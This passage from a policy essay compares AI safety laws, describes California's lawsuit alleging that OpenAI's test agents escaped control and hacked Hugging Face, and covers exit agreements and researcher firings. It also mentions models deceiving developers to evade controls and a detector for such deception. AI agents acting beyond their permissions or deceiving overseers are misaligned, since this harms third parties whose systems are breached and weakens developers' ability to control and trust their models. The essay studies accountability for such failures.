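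Labs can't opt out of a statute the way they can end an agreement with an assessor. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most powerful models since January 2026, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of such models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act, while Meta refused to sign.

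| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company publishes it, follows it and reviews it every year | Signatories give it to the EU's AI Office and assess it at least every year |
| Changes to the framework | The company publishes a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days | Signatories keep a dated log of what changed and why |
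| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Records | Five years for anything the company redacts from its published documents | Ten years for a model's documentation, five for records of serious incidents |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

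New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 was stricter about records and would have made a developer keep its full safety protocol, including dated revisions, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. A comprehensive federal bill is still before Congress, although OpenAI and Anthropic both support it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

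These duties belong to the company, so they still apply when a new head of safety takes over. But they mostly concern frameworks, models and incidents. Suppose the invented lab's published framework had listed the detector as a safeguard that must catch 90 of 100 planted deceptions. Replacing that figure with "useful signals" would probably be a material change under SB 53, and the lab would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. If the detector was only a research project, the lab could change the goal without telling anyone. The law therefore protects a bet only if the lab writes it into its framework, and a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the number out.

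California's retention rule has a similar gap. It would preserve a paragraph that the lab blacked out of its framework, but not a research proposal that the lab never meant to publish. The European code goes further, since signatories are expected to keep track of key decisions in assessing and reducing risk. A regulator who asked why a threshold had changed should then get an answer, provided the lab used that threshold to manage a model's risks.

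SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether an agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone would qualify.

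### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under much older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

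The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company it controls and "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add people or organizations later. The complaint names no individual. California does not have to identify the manager who approved the test environment or establish whether that manager still works at OpenAI. The state blames "an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, and attributes assurances given over nearly a decade to the company, whoever wrote them.

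*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties, a court order and any profits OpenAI made from the practices the state calls risky. The order could matter most for accountability over several years. An injunction would still bind OpenAI after changes of chief executive, and a judge could enforce it even if nobody at the company remembered why it existed.

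OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. The comparison with other labs has some merit, since Anthropic's models also acted without permission on real websites. But it is a better defense against the charge of negligence than against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own safeguards.

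The two sides also disagree about records. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information in late September. The state says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the case continues, the court can order OpenAI to produce internal documents. It can also make former employees testify under oath, a power no board or assessor has.

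These are still allegations, and a lawsuit is a poor way to judge most research bets. California could act because another company suffered an attack four months earlier. Nobody could sue the invented lab merely because its detector caught 60 deceptions instead of 90. A misleading public claim about the detector might be grounds for a suit, but the state usually has only four years to sue under its unfair competition law. If the lab made the claim in January 2024, that period would end in January 2028, the month of the verdict.

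Individuals can also be sued. In a June 2026 suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct. Leaving OpenAI would not end that claim. However, almost no one who makes an honest bet and then changes jobs would be liable under a recklessness standard.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A court can compel a former employee to speak, but for years OpenAI's contracts discouraged former staff from speaking voluntarily. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said he had expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

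Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Before the end of the month, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where it bound both sides. Anthropic had included the same kind of promise in some severance agreements. That summer it said it would stop doing so and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns.

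A promise like this is especially damaging to a long-horizon bet. Unlike a duty to keep secrets, a ban on criticism also stops people from giving opinions about public facts. If the detector's designer had been bound by OpenAI's old terms and read in 2027 that her lab was aiming for "useful signals", she could not have said that this was a step down.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda signed it, and six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous. The letter asked companies to drop bans on criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. It argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it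 covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

### Who has legal protection now

SB 53 met part of that request. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, and labs cannot use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the report.

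Former employees have stronger protection elsewhere. New York's general whistleblower law covers them, as does the EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But a researcher who learns that her old lab quietly lowered a research goal has probably not learned of a breach or a specific danger, so none of these laws clearly protects her if she reveals confidential details.

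### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of the alleged breach.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

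Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing what the three researchers shared. A lab is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee may sincerely think a document is harmless when it is not. OpenAI could let METR or the Safety and Security Committee review the evidence and publish a conclusion that omits the sensitive parts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Clearer rules for that work would help whichever side is right.

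The dispute shows how two of these checks depend on each other. An embedded assessor learns much of what matters by talking with employees, and an OpenAI researcher may now hesitate to answer METR's questions. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it seems not to protect her if she talks to METR without the lab's authorization.

The dismissals also removed Korbak and Balesni, who had backed one long-term safety bet since 2025, arguing that labs should keep models' reasoning readable. Balesni was working on the commitments meant to make that happen. Someone else at OpenAI can take over those commitments. In their letter, the three researchers urged the company to keep the commitments and to go ahead with the outside monitors it had promised.

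### What former staff can add

Former staff can explain why a lab made a bet, which no assessor or court could work out from test results. For example, Robinson could describe the thinking behind OpenAI's safety framework, and Brundage could dispute the company's account of GPT-2. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of losing control of AI.

Former staff's knowledge goes out of date, however. The detector's designer can say what the threshold of 90 was for, but not whether the lab had a good reason to change it after she left. Models change every few months, so someone who has left a lab and describes its current practices is often relying on friends who still work there.

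Money can bias former staff in either direction. Someone who still holds shares in a lab loses if its value falls, while someone who has joined a competitor may gain. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his shares makes it hard to argue that he spoke out for money, but it does not make his estimates more accurate. People who resign in protest are also not typical of those who leave, and people who left content have little reason to write essays about leaving.

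Confidentiality is the easiest limit to relax. When the detector's designer resigned in October 2025, the lab could have given her written permission to discuss the project's goals and reasons with her successor, the board and any embedded assessor until the project's verdict was in. The permission could still have barred her from sharing technical secrets with the press. An assessor who found "useful signals" in the 2027 plan could then have asked her what the original goal was.
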